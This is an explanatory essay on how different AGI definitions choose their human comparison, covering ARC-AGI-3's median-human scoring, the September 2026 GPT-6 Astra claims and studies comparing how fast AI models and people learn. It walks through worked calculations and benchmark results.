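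Goldfeder and colleagues point out that training on several tasks can also make a model worse at some of them. They cite AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as an example of what specialization can achieve. Results for GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, offer some support for both generality and specialization. According to the AGI Society, it scored 97.6 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, so a system can excel at mathematics without specializing in it. It scored only 41.4 percent on AutomationBench, a test of office workflows.

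### The human in each definition

In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues defined AGI as matching or exceeding "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They divide cognition into ten equally weighted areas, including mathematics, working memory and speed. GPT-4 scored 27 percent overall and GPT-5 57 percent, and both scored zero for storing new long-term memories. The definition leaves out physical skills and specialized professional know-how.

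GPT-5's score of 57 percent is the share of available points it earned, not the share of adults it outperformed. To meet the definition, a model must earn all of the points.

This requirement may be harder to meet than it sounds. The sample questions on general knowledge include the shape of the sulfur tetrafluoride molecule, the role of Iran's Guardian Council and the use of contrapposto, a relaxed standing pose, in ancient sculpture. Many well-educated adults could answer one of these questions, but few could answer all three. The paper counts knowledge familiar to most well-educated people and knowledge important enough that most of them have come across it. The second category includes a lot they have forgotten. A system with a perfect score would probably know more than almost any well-educated adult, though the paper explicitly says its standard is not an aggregate of them all.

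Burnell and colleagues would instead compare an AI with their representative sample of adults, reporting the percentage of the sample that it outperforms on each of ten faculties. These are perception, generation (producing speech, text and movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving and social cognition. The researchers describe what it would mean to score above the median or at the 99th percentile on all ten, but do not name either as the threshold for AGI.

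The ARC Prize, an organization that tests how well AI systems handle unfamiliar problems, defines AGI roughly as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. If "a human" can be a different person for each skill, the system has to learn whatever any specialist can learn, perhaps as fast as that specialist did. If the phrase means one typical adult, the list of skills is much shorter and the required speed is lower.

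Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, sets the standard above any human learner. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system would learn and reason better than people do, despite having read far less.

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The humans are presumably those who do the work for a living, so the comparison is with trained surgeons at surgery and trained electricians at wiring. No individual meets this standard, because nobody outperforms specialists in more than a few occupations.

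"Most" is also ambiguous. Suppose 60 percent of an economy's workers have caring jobs and earn 35 percent of its pay, while the rest have office jobs and earn 65 percent. An AI that outperformed people only at office jobs would do most of the valuable work as measured by pay, but not as measured by number of jobs. The shares would then change, since work that a cheap system can do tends to lose market value.

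| Definition | Which human | Which tasks | Must it have the skill or be able to learn it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | A well-educated adult | Ten areas of cognition | Mostly have it |
| Burnell and colleagues | A representative sample with upper secondary education | Ten faculties | Mostly have it, though one faculty is learning |
| ARC Prize | Unspecified | Any skill a human can acquire | Learn it |
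| OpenAI's charter | Unspecified, presumably workers in each job | Most economically valuable work | Have it |
| Goldfeder and colleagues | Unspecified, but the AI must exceed them | Any human task, plus other useful ones | Learn it |

### Definitions that almost everyone would fail

Critics of the more demanding definitions complain that they exclude nearly every person. A system that could do anything any human can do on a computer would have to equal Einstein at theoretical physics. No person would qualify, because no one is world-class at everything, yet people call this human-level AI. These critics would use "AGI" for a system comparable to an average adult and "superintelligence" for one that equals the best humans at everything.

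Defenders of a high bar reply that the important consequences people expect from AGI, including the dangers, depend on abilities that most people lack. An average adult does not invent drugs or prove theorems, so a machine that only matched that adult might not either. It could still matter a great deal, because a company could run thousands of copies of it. Matching an average office worker and surpassing every scientist are different enough milestones to need separate names. Otherwise, people may expect the first to have the effects that others predicted for the second.

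Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote a list of ten tasks that shows how easily the standards can mix. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) presents the list as a concrete version of the well-educated adult standard. Such an adult can certainly laugh at the right moments in a film, and can perhaps master a new video game within hours, but hardly any could write an Oscar-caliber screenplay, which is also on the list. Marcus and Brundage would take success on at least eight of the ten tasks as strong evidence of generality, so a system could fail the screenplay task and still pass.

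Another suggestion is that an AGI should perform every computer task at least as well as a median person with a month's training. The training matters because many people have never learned the rules of chess, but most people would expect an AGI to play a passable game. The AI could have the same training if it needed it, since no system can know a company's confidential procedures in advance.

This standard is the closest of these to a realistic learner, but a month of training suits some tasks much better than others. At 40 hours a week, a month provides about 170 hours, which may be enough to learn to process invoices but is far too little to learn to design a computer chip. An AI could therefore meet the standard for chip design while being almost useless at it. Allowing each task the training that people normally receive for it, from a few hours to several years, would solve this problem.

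Nobody could take a month's training in every task. Training for 500 tasks would take almost 42 years, and the trainee would have forgotten many of the early tasks by the end. The comparison is therefore with 500 people who each learn one task.

### The standards as inequalities

Let *A*(*t*, *b*) be the AI's performance on task *t* after an amount *b* of experience with it. Let *H*_q(*t*, *b*) be the *q*-th quantile of adults' performance after the same experience. *H*_0.5 is the median adult's performance and *H*_1 is the best adult's. If *b* is zero, neither the AI nor the adults have practised the task, but both bring what they learned before.

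Three possible standards are:

- **The best human on every task:** *A*(*t*, 0) ≥ *H*_1(*t*, *b*) for every task *t* and every amount of human experience *b*.
- **The untrained median adult:** *A*(*t*, 0) ≥ *H*_0.5(*t*, 0) for every task *t*.
- **The median adult after equal training:** *A*(*t*, *b*) ≥ *H*_0.5(*t*, *b*) for every task *t*, with *b* set at, for example, one month.

Here are some invented scores for one AI on three tasks:

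| Task | AI, untrained | AI after a month | Median adult, untrained | Median adult after a month | Best adult |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizing a contract | 80 | 82 | 50 | 60 | 97 |
| Keeping accounts | 60 | 65 | 20 | 75 | 99 |
| Playing a new board game | 35 | 40 | 30 | 70 | 98 |

This AI beats the untrained median adult at all three tasks, but it beats the trained median adult only at summarizing contracts. It scores far below the best adult on every task. Its developer could call it better than human and a critic could call it worse, both citing accurate scores.

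An AI that met the best-human standard would also meet both median standards, as long as training did not make it worse. Meeting one median standard does not guarantee meeting the other. The AI in the table meets the untrained standard but fails the trained one. An AI that started behind people but learned faster could do the reverse.

OpenAI's charter replaces "every task" with a majority of valuable work. It requires

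Σ *w*(*t*) > 0.5

where *w*(*t*) is task *t*'s share of the value of all work, and the sum includes only the tasks on which *A*(*t*, 0) > *H*_q(*t*, *b*_t). The term *b*_t is the experience that workers in that job usually have. The charter does not specify *q*, so the AI might have to beat a typical surgeon or the best one.

"Equal training" also needs a unit, such as the amount of text or the amount of time. A model can process in seconds a textbook that takes an adult a month to read, so giving both the same text is very different from giving them the same time.

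### Beating the median at everything

In each of these inequalities, *H*_q can refer to a different person for each task. The adult with the median score for summarizing contracts may be a terrible bookkeeper. Reaching the median on every task is therefore harder than matching a typical adult.

The ten faculties proposed by Burnell and colleagues can show how much harder. The calculation that follows is not in their paper, and the correlations in it are assumptions. Suppose first that a person's score on one faculty reveals nothing about their score on another. The chance of beating the median is one half for each faculty, so the share of people who beat it on all ten is

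0.5¹⁰ = 1/1,024, or about 0.1 percent.

People who do well on one cognitive test usually do well on others, so that figure is too low. Suppose instead that scores are normally distributed and every pair of faculties has a correlation of 0.5. Each score, measured from the median, then behaves like the sum of a general part *G*, shared by all ten faculties, and a specific part *S*_i, particular to each. The two parts are independent and have equal variance across people.

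A person beats the median on faculty *i* if *G* + *S*_i is above zero, which means *S*_i is greater than −*G*. They beat it on all ten faculties if −*G* is smaller than all ten specific parts. These eleven numbers are independent draws from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to be the smallest. Therefore 1/11 of people, or about 9 percent, beat the median on every faculty.

The other 91 percent are below the median on at least one faculty. Burnell and colleagues say that an AI in that position has significant cognitive weaknesses and is likely to struggle in some real-world situations. The same description would apply to about nine in ten adults, and it is probably accurate for them.

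An AI exactly at the median on all ten faculties matches or beats a person on all of them only if that person is never above the median. By symmetry, this is also true of only 0.1 to 9 percent of people. Burnell and colleagues write that a system above the median on all ten matches the abilities of at least half the sample. That is correct for each faculty separately, but the system may match far fewer than half of the people on all ten.

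| AI's level on all ten faculties | Adults it matches on every faculty | Adults who reach that level on every faculty |
|---|---|---|
| Median, no correlation | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Median, correlation of 0.5 | 9% | 9% |
| 99th percentile, no correlation | 90% | Practically nobody |
| 99th percentile, correlation of 0.5 | 93% | About 1 in 100,000 |

Burnell and colleagues say that a system at the 99th percentile on all ten faculties would match almost anyone. However, 7 to 10 percent of people would still beat it on at least one faculty, and a person who scored that high on all ten would be extraordinarily rare. An AGI definition that requires such scores therefore describes an idealized generalist, even though each percentile is based on real adults.

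Researchers could avoid this by giving every participant all the tests and reporting the share of individual adults whom an AI matches on every faculty. That share would still depend on how they divided up cognition. With the same correlation of 0.5, splitting the ten faculties into twenty would reduce the share from 9 percent to 1/21, or just under 5 percent, for the same people and the same AI.

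### The claims of September 2026

Greg Brockman ended OpenAI's September 3 press briefing on GPT-6 Astra by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". He left users to decide whether the model met the definition of AGI (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*).

*OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes a report from the briefing in which Brockman calls AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". When someone asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, he described AGI as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". The question once mattered legally because an earlier agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft tied contractual terms to AGI. Brockman said this was no longer the case.

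Jensen Huang made his announcement three days later. He had also announced AGI in March, when his standard was the ability to create a company worth $1 billion. Roytburg notes that Huang did not mention that standard in September. On an earnings call in August, Huang had called the milestone senseless and said that AGI was already here for certain tasks, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. AGI "for certain tasks" is hard to distinguish from narrow AI.

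Almost no adult could meet Huang's March standard, and those who have built such companies also needed investors, employees and luck. Gil Luria, a technology analyst, told Roytburg that the idea remains hypothetical until an AI, or one person working with an AI, builds a billion-dollar business. Both executives had a commercial interest in the announcement, since OpenAI sells access to Astra and had trained it on NVIDIA's chips.

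The economist Basil Halperin used the well-educated adult as his standard and reached the opposite conclusion. He told Roytburg that AI had "absolutely" not achieved AGI, and described asking GPT-5.6 to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify. The model succeeded, but he had to supervise it for three hours. His example shows that a model can be impressive and still need more help than a competent adult, but it covers only one task and involves GPT-5.6 rather than Astra.

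Neither Brockman nor Huang had named a standard, so the AGI Society compared Astra's results with a range of tests that researchers had proposed over the years. Many of the results are percentages of problems solved, which don't show how an adult would have done. Some of the most striking evidence came from a different OpenAI model. Within days of the two statements, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model had produced the proposed proof, and OpenAI then used Astra to formalize and check it.

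The ARC Prize compared Astra directly with people on a set of unfamiliar interactive tasks called ARC-AGI-3. Astra used fewer actions than the median human on most levels, but the ARC Prize cautions that even a perfect score would not prove a system is AGI.

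## How ARC-AGI-3 sets its human baseline

GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than "the median human" on most levels of ARC-AGI-3, but each level's median includes only the people who completed that level. This is one of several choices that affect what a score means. The ARC Prize has published enough human data to show how much some of these choices matter.

ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 small puzzle games, which the ARC Prize calls environments. Players see a 64 by 64 grid of coloured squares. Depending on the game, they can use up to five keys, undo a move or select a square. Nobody tells them what the keys do or how to win. A player might press a key, notice that a block moves, and only later discover that the level ends when the block reaches a certain place. Later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

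The technical paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that the games contain no words, numbers or cultural conventions such as green for "go", so general knowledge helps little. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reactions don't help either. Anyone can play 25 of the games online. The other 110 are private, and the ARC Prize uses 55 of them to test commercial models.

### The people who played

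ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes a study of 458 members of the public at a testing centre in San Francisco, though the technical paper reports 486. Participants received about $130 for each 90-minute session, plus $5 for every game they solved. They had one attempt at each game but could restart their current level.

The participants varied in age, education, income and occupation. Burnell and colleagues recommend balancing the sample to match the population, but the researchers did not do this. People who are free to spend 90 minutes at a testing centre may be better or worse at puzzles than other adults.

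The payment also gave people a reason to abandon hard games, since they could earn more by moving on to an easier one. Half of the unsuccessful attempts lasted less than 5.9 minutes, though players had 20 minutes before anyone prompted them to finish. Some of those who gave up would presumably have solved the game with more time or a larger reward. But the researchers probably raised the success rate by excluding sessions in which people rushed through games with little effort and by not counting attempts of 30 actions or fewer.

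The researchers tested 414 candidate games, most on about ten people each, and accepted a game only if at least two people solved every level. They revised or dropped the rest. The claim that humans can solve 100 percent of the games follows from this selection rule. It doesn't mean that any one person can solve them all, because different people could have solved different games. A participant typically tried about nine games in a session, so nobody came close to attempting all 135.

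Two successes among ten players is also weak evidence that a game is easy. Suppose only one adult in ten could solve a particular game. The chance that at least two of ten random adults would solve it is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ − 10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹ = 0.26

A game that 90 percent of adults would fail could therefore pass the test about a quarter of the time.

### From actions to a score

The score depends on how many actions a player takes. An action is a move that affects the game, so a model can reason for as long as it likes between moves at no cost to its score. The ARC Prize documentation sets out the calculation:

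1. Rank the people who completed a level by how few actions they used, and take the middle person's number, *h*. If there are two middle people, take the slower one.
2. Divide *h* by *a*, the number of actions the AI used, and square the result. The maximum for a level is 1.15, and an unfinished level scores zero.
3. Average the level scores within each game, giving level 1 a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on.
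4. If the result is higher than the weighted share of levels the AI completed, reduce it to that share.
5. Average the scores for all the games.

For a completed level, the score is

*S* = min(1.15, (*h* / *a*)²)

The technical paper's formula applies the cap before squaring, which would allow 1.32, but the paper's explanation also gives 115 percent as the maximum.

Here is an invented game with five levels, in which the AI fails the last one:

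| Level | Human baseline (actions) | AI (actions) | Level score | Weight | Score × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 20 | 10 | 1.15 | 2 | 2.30 |
| 3 | 20 | 25 | 0.64 | 3 | 1.92 |
| 4 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 | 4 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 40 | Not completed | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The total is 6.22 out of 15, or 41 percent. The AI completed levels worth 10 of the 15 points, so it could not have scored more than 67 percent however efficiently it played.

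On level 4, the AI took twice as many actions as the baseline, so squaring lowers its score from 50 percent to 25. The ARC Prize wants to penalize systems that try moves almost blindly until something works. To save money, it also stops an AI that has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level. The lowest possible score for a completed level is therefore 4 percent.

The cap, by contrast, limits how much very efficient players can gain. An AI reaches the maximum of 1.15 by using about 7 percent fewer actions than the baseline, and gains nothing more by using half as many. The score therefore separates slow players from average ones much better than it separates good players from excellent ones.

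### From the second-best player to the median

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, its human baseline was the performance of the second-best of ten first-time players. The Decoder reported that the ARC Prize left out the top player to avoid relying on an unusually good result. The maximum score for a level was 100 percent.

In April the ARC Prize changed the baseline from the second-best player to the median player and raised the score cap to 115 percent. One reason was that a single unlucky choice could largely determine a player's score when the baseline was very efficient. On at least one level, an early choice could rule out the shortest solution before the player had any way to know it. The other reason was that someone could easily beat the baseline on every level but one and still finish below 100 percent.

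The first change makes the human standard considerably easier to meet. Suppose five people complete a level in 20, 24, 36, 40 and 60 actions, and an AI takes 48. The AI scores (24/48)², or 25 percent, when measured against the second-best person, and (36/48)², or 56 percent, when measured against the median.

Yet the ARC Prize found that the two changes together raised scores by only 0.5 percentage points, for humans and AI alike. The AI gain was small because models then scored below 1 percent. They can't have completed most levels, and an unfinished level scores zero whatever the baseline. Half a point was still large relative to those scores, and the same changes would have done far more for a slow model that finished most levels. The small effect on human scores is more surprising, and the ARC Prize does not explain how it calculated the average.

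The higher cap also changes what a perfect score means. The ARC Prize describes 100 percent as matching or beating the median on every level, but a model can now make up for a weak level with strong results on others. If it reaches the cap on the first four levels of a five-level game, it can use 19 percent more actions than the baseline on the fifth and still score 100 percent.

### How ordinary players did

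The data for the 25 public games record 342 plays, and players solved the game in 145 of them (42 percent). One game, lp85, had 54 plays, and the others had between 10 and 15 each. Without lp85, the figure is 45 percent.

All ten people who played the easiest game solved it, while only two of 14 solved the hardest. In 15 of the 25 games, fewer than half the players succeeded, so a randomly chosen player was more likely to fail a typical game than to solve it.

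Failed players still count toward the baseline on the levels they completed, but they drop out of later ones. In the game sp80, for example, the baseline for the last level depends on just two of 12 people:

| Level of sp80 | Players who completed it, out of 12 | Player who sets the baseline | Share of the game's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | At least 10 | 6th or 7th | 5% |
| 2 | 7 | 4th | 10% |
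| 3 | 5 | 3rd | 14% |
| 4 | 5 | 3rd | 19% |
| 5 | 3 | 2nd | 24% |
| 6 | 2 | 2nd | 29% |

The levels that count most therefore have baselines set by the most select group of players. On the last two levels, the second-best player is also the median player, so using the median instead would not change the baseline. A different player can set the baseline on each level, so the "human" in the final score may be a composite of several people.

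The median participant in sp80 completed two of the six levels. Under the rules for AI, that person could score no more than (1 + 2)/21, or 14 percent, even with perfect efficiency.

The same calculation gives a rough ceiling for the average participant. For each public game except lp85, the ARC Prize lists how many levels the ten best players completed, and those ten are nearly all the participants. If each remaining player got as far as the listed results allow, and nobody lost points for inefficiency, the average score would be about 64 percent. The true average must be lower, because by definition some of the people who complete a level are slower than the median.

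The forum user momom2 reached a similar conclusion from the technical paper's graphs, estimating the human average at between 40 and 80 percent. They called the contrast between "100% human-solvable" and "<1% AI solved" "basically p-hacking", meaning that the researchers had chosen their measures to get a striking result. The accusation goes too far, since the paper states its rules openly, but the two numbers do measure different things. The 100 percent is the share of games that at least two people solved, while the figure of less than 1 percent is an efficiency score on which most people would also fall short of full marks. On the same scale, the gap in March 2026 was still enormous, with AI scoring less than 1 percent and the average participant at most about 64 percent.

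### Scores since March 2026

In March, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score of the leading models, at 0.50 percent. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol later reached 7.8 percent, and Claude Opus 5 raised the record to 30.2 percent, according to The Decoder.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model, released in September, scored 62.7 percent with the standard harness and 99.9 percent with OpenAI's own. A harness is the software that connects a model to the test and controls what it remembers. The standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. OpenAI's harness also keeps the model's earlier reasoning and condenses the record when it gets too long.

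OpenAI had already argued that the test conditions matter. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of one game. No leading model had got past the first level of that game under the official conditions, while eight of 11 people had solved it. According to The Decoder, the ARC Prize replied that a standard setup allows fair comparisons between companies.

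The gap between the harnesses persists in newer models:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |

*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures for the three newer models, except for Claude Fable 5.2's higher score, which is in ARC Prize's *Results*.

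The standard harness is a sensible way to compare models, but the provider's harness seems fairer for comparing a model with a person, because no participant had to forget their reasoning after every move and rely on notes. The ARC Prize also tried Astra in a third harness that let it write and run code, and the model built small programs to map mazes and plan routes. The ARC Prize points out that the human participants had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad, so the conditions were not equal.

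With OpenAI's harness, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and 51.7 percent fewer on average. These figures come from a run at the highest reasoning setting, which scored 98.6 percent; the 99.9 percent score came from a lower setting. If anything, the action counts understate Astra's lead over the people tested, because each level's baseline leaves out everyone who failed it.

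Astra's 62.7 percent with the standard harness can't be compared directly with the 64 percent ceiling for the average participant, because Astra played the private games and the ceiling comes from the public ones. The technical paper describes the private games as much harder for both humans and AI, whereas the ARC Prize testing policy describes the public games as harder than the private ones used for commercial models. Without human results for those 55 private games, it is impossible to tell whether Astra did better or worse than the average participant under the standard conditions. With OpenAI's harness, Astra scored 99.9 percent, so there is little doubt that it at least roughly matched the average participant.

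Counting actions doesn't measure financial cost. Astra needed less experience of a game than people did, but it was much more expensive to run. The 99.9 percent run cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or roughly $340 a game, while the ARC Prize paid its participants about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

### Why the ARC Prize does not call this AGI

The ARC Prize calls Astra's result a major milestone but does not claim that Astra is AGI. It points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. Real work often lacks this clarity and consistency. A manager dealing with an unhappy customer may not know what would count as success, and the same reply may calm one customer and annoy another.

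These are good reasons, given that the ARC Prize defines AGI by the ability to learn any skill a human can. Astra's result is strong evidence that it can work out the rules of small, unfamiliar games, but offers little evidence about whether it could learn a job over several months.

However, the same reasoning limits what the earlier low scores could show. The post that introduced the human data said that AGI did not yet exist and called the dataset "the receipt". If success on these games doesn't prove that a system is AGI, failure is evidence of a gap only if an AGI must be able to play them. The ARC Prize's definition of AGI requires this, but a definition based on economically valuable work might not.

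The ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. According to Faisal, it will test whether AI can create new ideas instead of applying known ones. Many members of the public might do badly on it, and the ARC Prize will again have to decide whose performance to use as the standard. Using professional inventors would make the standard much more demanding than the one Astra has just met.

### What to report about a human baseline

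*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, but its advice on human baselines applies more widely. Under the standard, developers should report how many people took part, their qualifications and how the researchers recruited them. They should also describe the testing conditions, including any resources people could use, and list differences between the human and AI tests. Developers without a human baseline should explain why one would be inappropriate or impractical, and offer another point of comparison.

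The ARC Prize does well on several of these points. It describes the sessions, payments and time limits in detail, and anyone can replay the 342 attempts at the public games move by move. It says less about how it recruited its participants, and it gives two different totals, 458 and 486, that need to be reconciled.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* also asks for a short justification if the human result is neither an average nor the same measure as the AI's. The ARC Prize justifies its median by saying it reduces the influence of luck and unusually good players. But readers who see "100% solvable by humans" beside an AI's score can easily assume the average person would score 100 percent.

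The simplest remedy would be to score every participant by the rules used for AI, then publish the average and the range. The ARC Prize could do this for the private games too without revealing how they work. It could also report the share of people who completed each level, so readers would know whether a baseline came from ten people or two.

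## How fast AI systems learn compared with people

GPT-6 Astra completed most levels of ARC-AGI-3 in fewer actions than the median human player. But before its first game it had processed far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, and playing the games did not change its weights. These facts concern in-context learning, pretraining (the initial training, in which a model learns to predict a huge collection of text) and continual learning, respectively. A model can be ahead of people at one kind of learning and far behind at another.

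### Pretraining and childhood

Based on estimates by Brysbaert and colleagues, a person who gets all their language from conversation takes in roughly 312 million tokens over 20 years, and a person who reads for every waking minute takes in 2.8 billion. Qwen2-0.5B was trained on 12 trillion tokens, about 38,000 times the lower figure and 4,300 times the higher one.

This ratio is partly due to a commercial choice. Lee and colleagues note that Qwen2-0.5B was trained on about 1,200 times as much text as would make the best use of computing power during training. Developers accept this waste because a small, heavily trained model is cheap to run. The efficient amount would have been about 10 billion tokens, or 32 times what the conversationalist hears, but a model that small trained on so little text would write much worse than an ordinary 20-year-old.

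The usual objection to comparing people and AI systems by token count is that it leaves out evolution, which shaped the brain long before a child hears a word, and the years children spend seeing and handling things. On this view, a fair comparison would be between pretraining and the combination of evolution and childhood.

The point about childhood is a good one, since a toddler who hears "cup" while holding one probably gets more from the word than a model that only reads it. Evolution is less convincing as a source of knowledge. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, which can store at most 750 megabytes, while 12 trillion tokens of text take up about 50 terabytes, so evolution can't have passed down anything close to that much information. It may have passed down a very good way of learning, but that would only explain why people need less experience than models do.

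Nearly every child learns to talk from a tiny fraction of the language in a model's training text, so this gap does not depend on choosing an exceptional person. The gap matters less to an employer, who encounters both the adult and the model after they have been trained and wants to know how quickly each will learn something new. Lee and colleagues report that models learn much more efficiently from their current input than in pretraining, but still less efficiently than people.

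### Learning an unfamiliar game

*Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared eight AI models with 32 adults aged 19 to 36 who had learned simple video games in a brain scanner. Each person played six games of nine levels, with 60 seconds per level. They saw coloured shapes on a grid and had to discover what each one did. The models, from the Qwen 3.5 and DeepSeek families, received the same information as text, plus some general hints about how such games work.

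Most of the models needed about as many moves as people to win a level for the first time. The models also advanced through the levels about as quickly as people did. Two conventional game-playing programs, which learn by adjusting their weights during play, needed orders of magnitude more moves to win a level for the first time.

A count of moves to the first win includes only levels the player won, so a model that wins only easy levels can look quick. People solved 75 percent of their levels, while the models solved between 11 and 65 percent.

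Even the gap between 75 and 65 percent is hard to interpret. People must have lost some levels they understood because of the one-minute limit, whereas models had no time limit on their moves. On the other hand, a model had to win a level twice in a row to reach the next one, so a model that got stuck early missed every later level, while people in the scanner moved on after a minute whether they had won or not.

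People were also better at using what they had just learned. They took a median of 32 moves to win a level again, compared with 45 to 88 for the models. Some models replayed their first winning route exactly, including the detours, although the larger ones did this less and the DeepSeek models hardly did it.

These 32 people were not selected for their skill at games, so their results are a reasonable guide to typical young adults. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports results for both typical and top players, and the result reverses depending on which group is used.

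The benchmark has 20 new text games with hidden rules, some of which contradict common sense. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player get promoted and working hard does not. Players attempt each game five or ten times and can use what they learned on earlier attempts. A player scores 100 by matching a reference score, which for most games is the best possible.

Between 21 and 30 college students played each game. The researchers paid them to take part, offered a bonus for the highest scores, and did not let them use AI or write code. In the table, Claude Code and OpenCode are harnesses.

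| Player | Best score | Average over all attempts | Gain from early to late attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best student in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | 21.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 | 27.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in OpenCode | 80.1 | 61.0 | 23.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra in OpenCode | 76.2 | 56.1 | 23.8 |
| Top five students in each game | 75.1 | 47.1 | 17.1 |
| Average student | 43.6 | 31.2 | 10.4 |
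| GPT-5 Mini in OpenCode | 34.0 | 22.3 | 9.2 |

Li and colleagues emphasize that the top human players reached higher peaks than any agent. But the "best student" is picked afterwards from more than 20 people and can be a different person in each game, while an agent's best score is the average of its peaks in three runs. If the scores of 25 people differed only by luck, the highest would typically be about two standard deviations above the average. It would be fairer to compare the best of 25 students with the best of 25 runs.

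The average student scored 43.6, below ten of the eleven models tested in OpenCode, and improved less than half as much with practice as the leading models. That average may understate what the students could have done with more effort. In a game about predicting a machine's outputs, the two highest-scoring students ran 40 and 17 tests on their first attempts and none on their last. They may have been confident, bored or frustrated. The models could also write code, and one used a program to work out the machine's hidden settings.

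The best students beat Opus 5.5 at games that required finding a new strategy. In one such game, players combine ingredients to make valuable gems. In one run, after a combination failed, Opus 5 never again combined gems of that grade and kept repeating a plan worth 426 points, when 791 were possible. Opus 5.5 beat the best students at a rescue that required many steps in the right order, and at the machine game.

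The top three students varied their actions more between attempts than agents running Opus 5 did. After a worse score, the students set a personal best on the next attempt 33 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent for the agents. The human figure comes from only 39 such cases, so it is only weak evidence.

*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) found a similar difference when players chose their own goals. In the experiment, 175 people and five models could brew any of six potions over 144 trials, then faced a surprise test on all six. People gradually explored, although they got nothing extra for learning the recipes. Most models found one recipe and repeated it, or did poorly throughout. Repeating a recipe that works is a sensible way to keep succeeding, but the player learns nothing new. The models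 dated from 2025, though a later check with GPT-5.4 led to the same conclusion.

### What hours of feedback add

Games like these take minutes, but most useful work takes longer. *EdgeBench* (2026), from the Chinese company ByteDance, gave five models at least 12 hours on each of 134 tasks, ranging from proving theorems to improving large computer programs. The models could test their work and submit it for grading as they went. Claude Opus 4.8 led with an average score of 39.0 out of 100 after two hours, 45.7 after four and 51.3 after twelve. It reached about three quarters of its twelve-hour score in the first two hours.

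The average scores closely followed a curve of this form:

*S*(*t*) = *S*_max / (1 + (*t*_mid / *t*)^*β*)

Here *S*_max is the score the curve approaches, *t*_mid is the time taken to reach half of it, and *β* sets how sharply the score rises. If *t*_mid is one hour and *β* is 1, an agent reaches half of *S*_max after one hour, two thirds after two hours and four fifths after four.

Averaging makes the AI learning curve smooth, as it does with human practice curves. On individual tasks, scores often stayed flat for hours and then jumped. They could not fall, because the benchmark counts the best result so far.

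A longer run gives an agent more time to learn, but also more chances to get lucky. To separate these effects, the researchers gave Opus 4.8 12 hours on each of 17 tasks, either in one continuous run or in six fresh starts of two hours each. The continuous run scored 43.0, while the best of the six fresh starts scored 36.1. This gap of about seven points is good evidence that the model used its experience.

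Newer models also improved faster. On 18 tasks where all the models began at about the same level, the amount the leading models gained in two hours roughly doubled every three months between September 2025 and April 2026. Choosing such tasks was wise because different starting levels can greatly distort comparisons between students. The trend cannot continue for long, however, because scores cannot exceed 100.

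*EdgeBench* has no human learning curves to compare with these. It estimates that experts would need an average of 57 hours per task, but that measures the amount of work, not how fast they would improve. In one task, an agent submitted 224 versions of its work in 12 hours, about one every three minutes, and only 27 raised its best score by 0.1 points or more. A person would make far fewer attempts and need to learn more from each. An agent may therefore learn more than a person in a day but less from each attempt.

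### Why models do not learn on the job

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) considers the lack of continual learning a fundamental obstacle to using language models as employees. He spent more than 100 hours building tools to tidy transcripts and pick out clips, and rated the models five out of ten at these tasks. His human editors became very good by noticing many small things about his audience and their own work. A model could pick up his style partway through a session, but lost it when the session ended.

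Patel doubts that written instructions can fill the gap. He imagines teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next student notes on what went wrong. No student would learn to play that way, however good the notes became.

A later essay by Patel (2025), *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, adds that jobs contain countless tasks too small and local to train for separately. He describes a biologist who must decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage (a type of immune cell) or only looks like one. A developer could train a model to do this, but would then need to train it for each of the laboratory's other small tasks.

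Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to the first essay that the difference is one of degree. People seem to learn at work by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting, and reinforcement learning, which trains a model on the results of its own actions, could work similarly. Models are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each example, but they are improving at both. Greenblatt also thought that models could not do many useful tasks for other reasons, such as confusion or poor planning.

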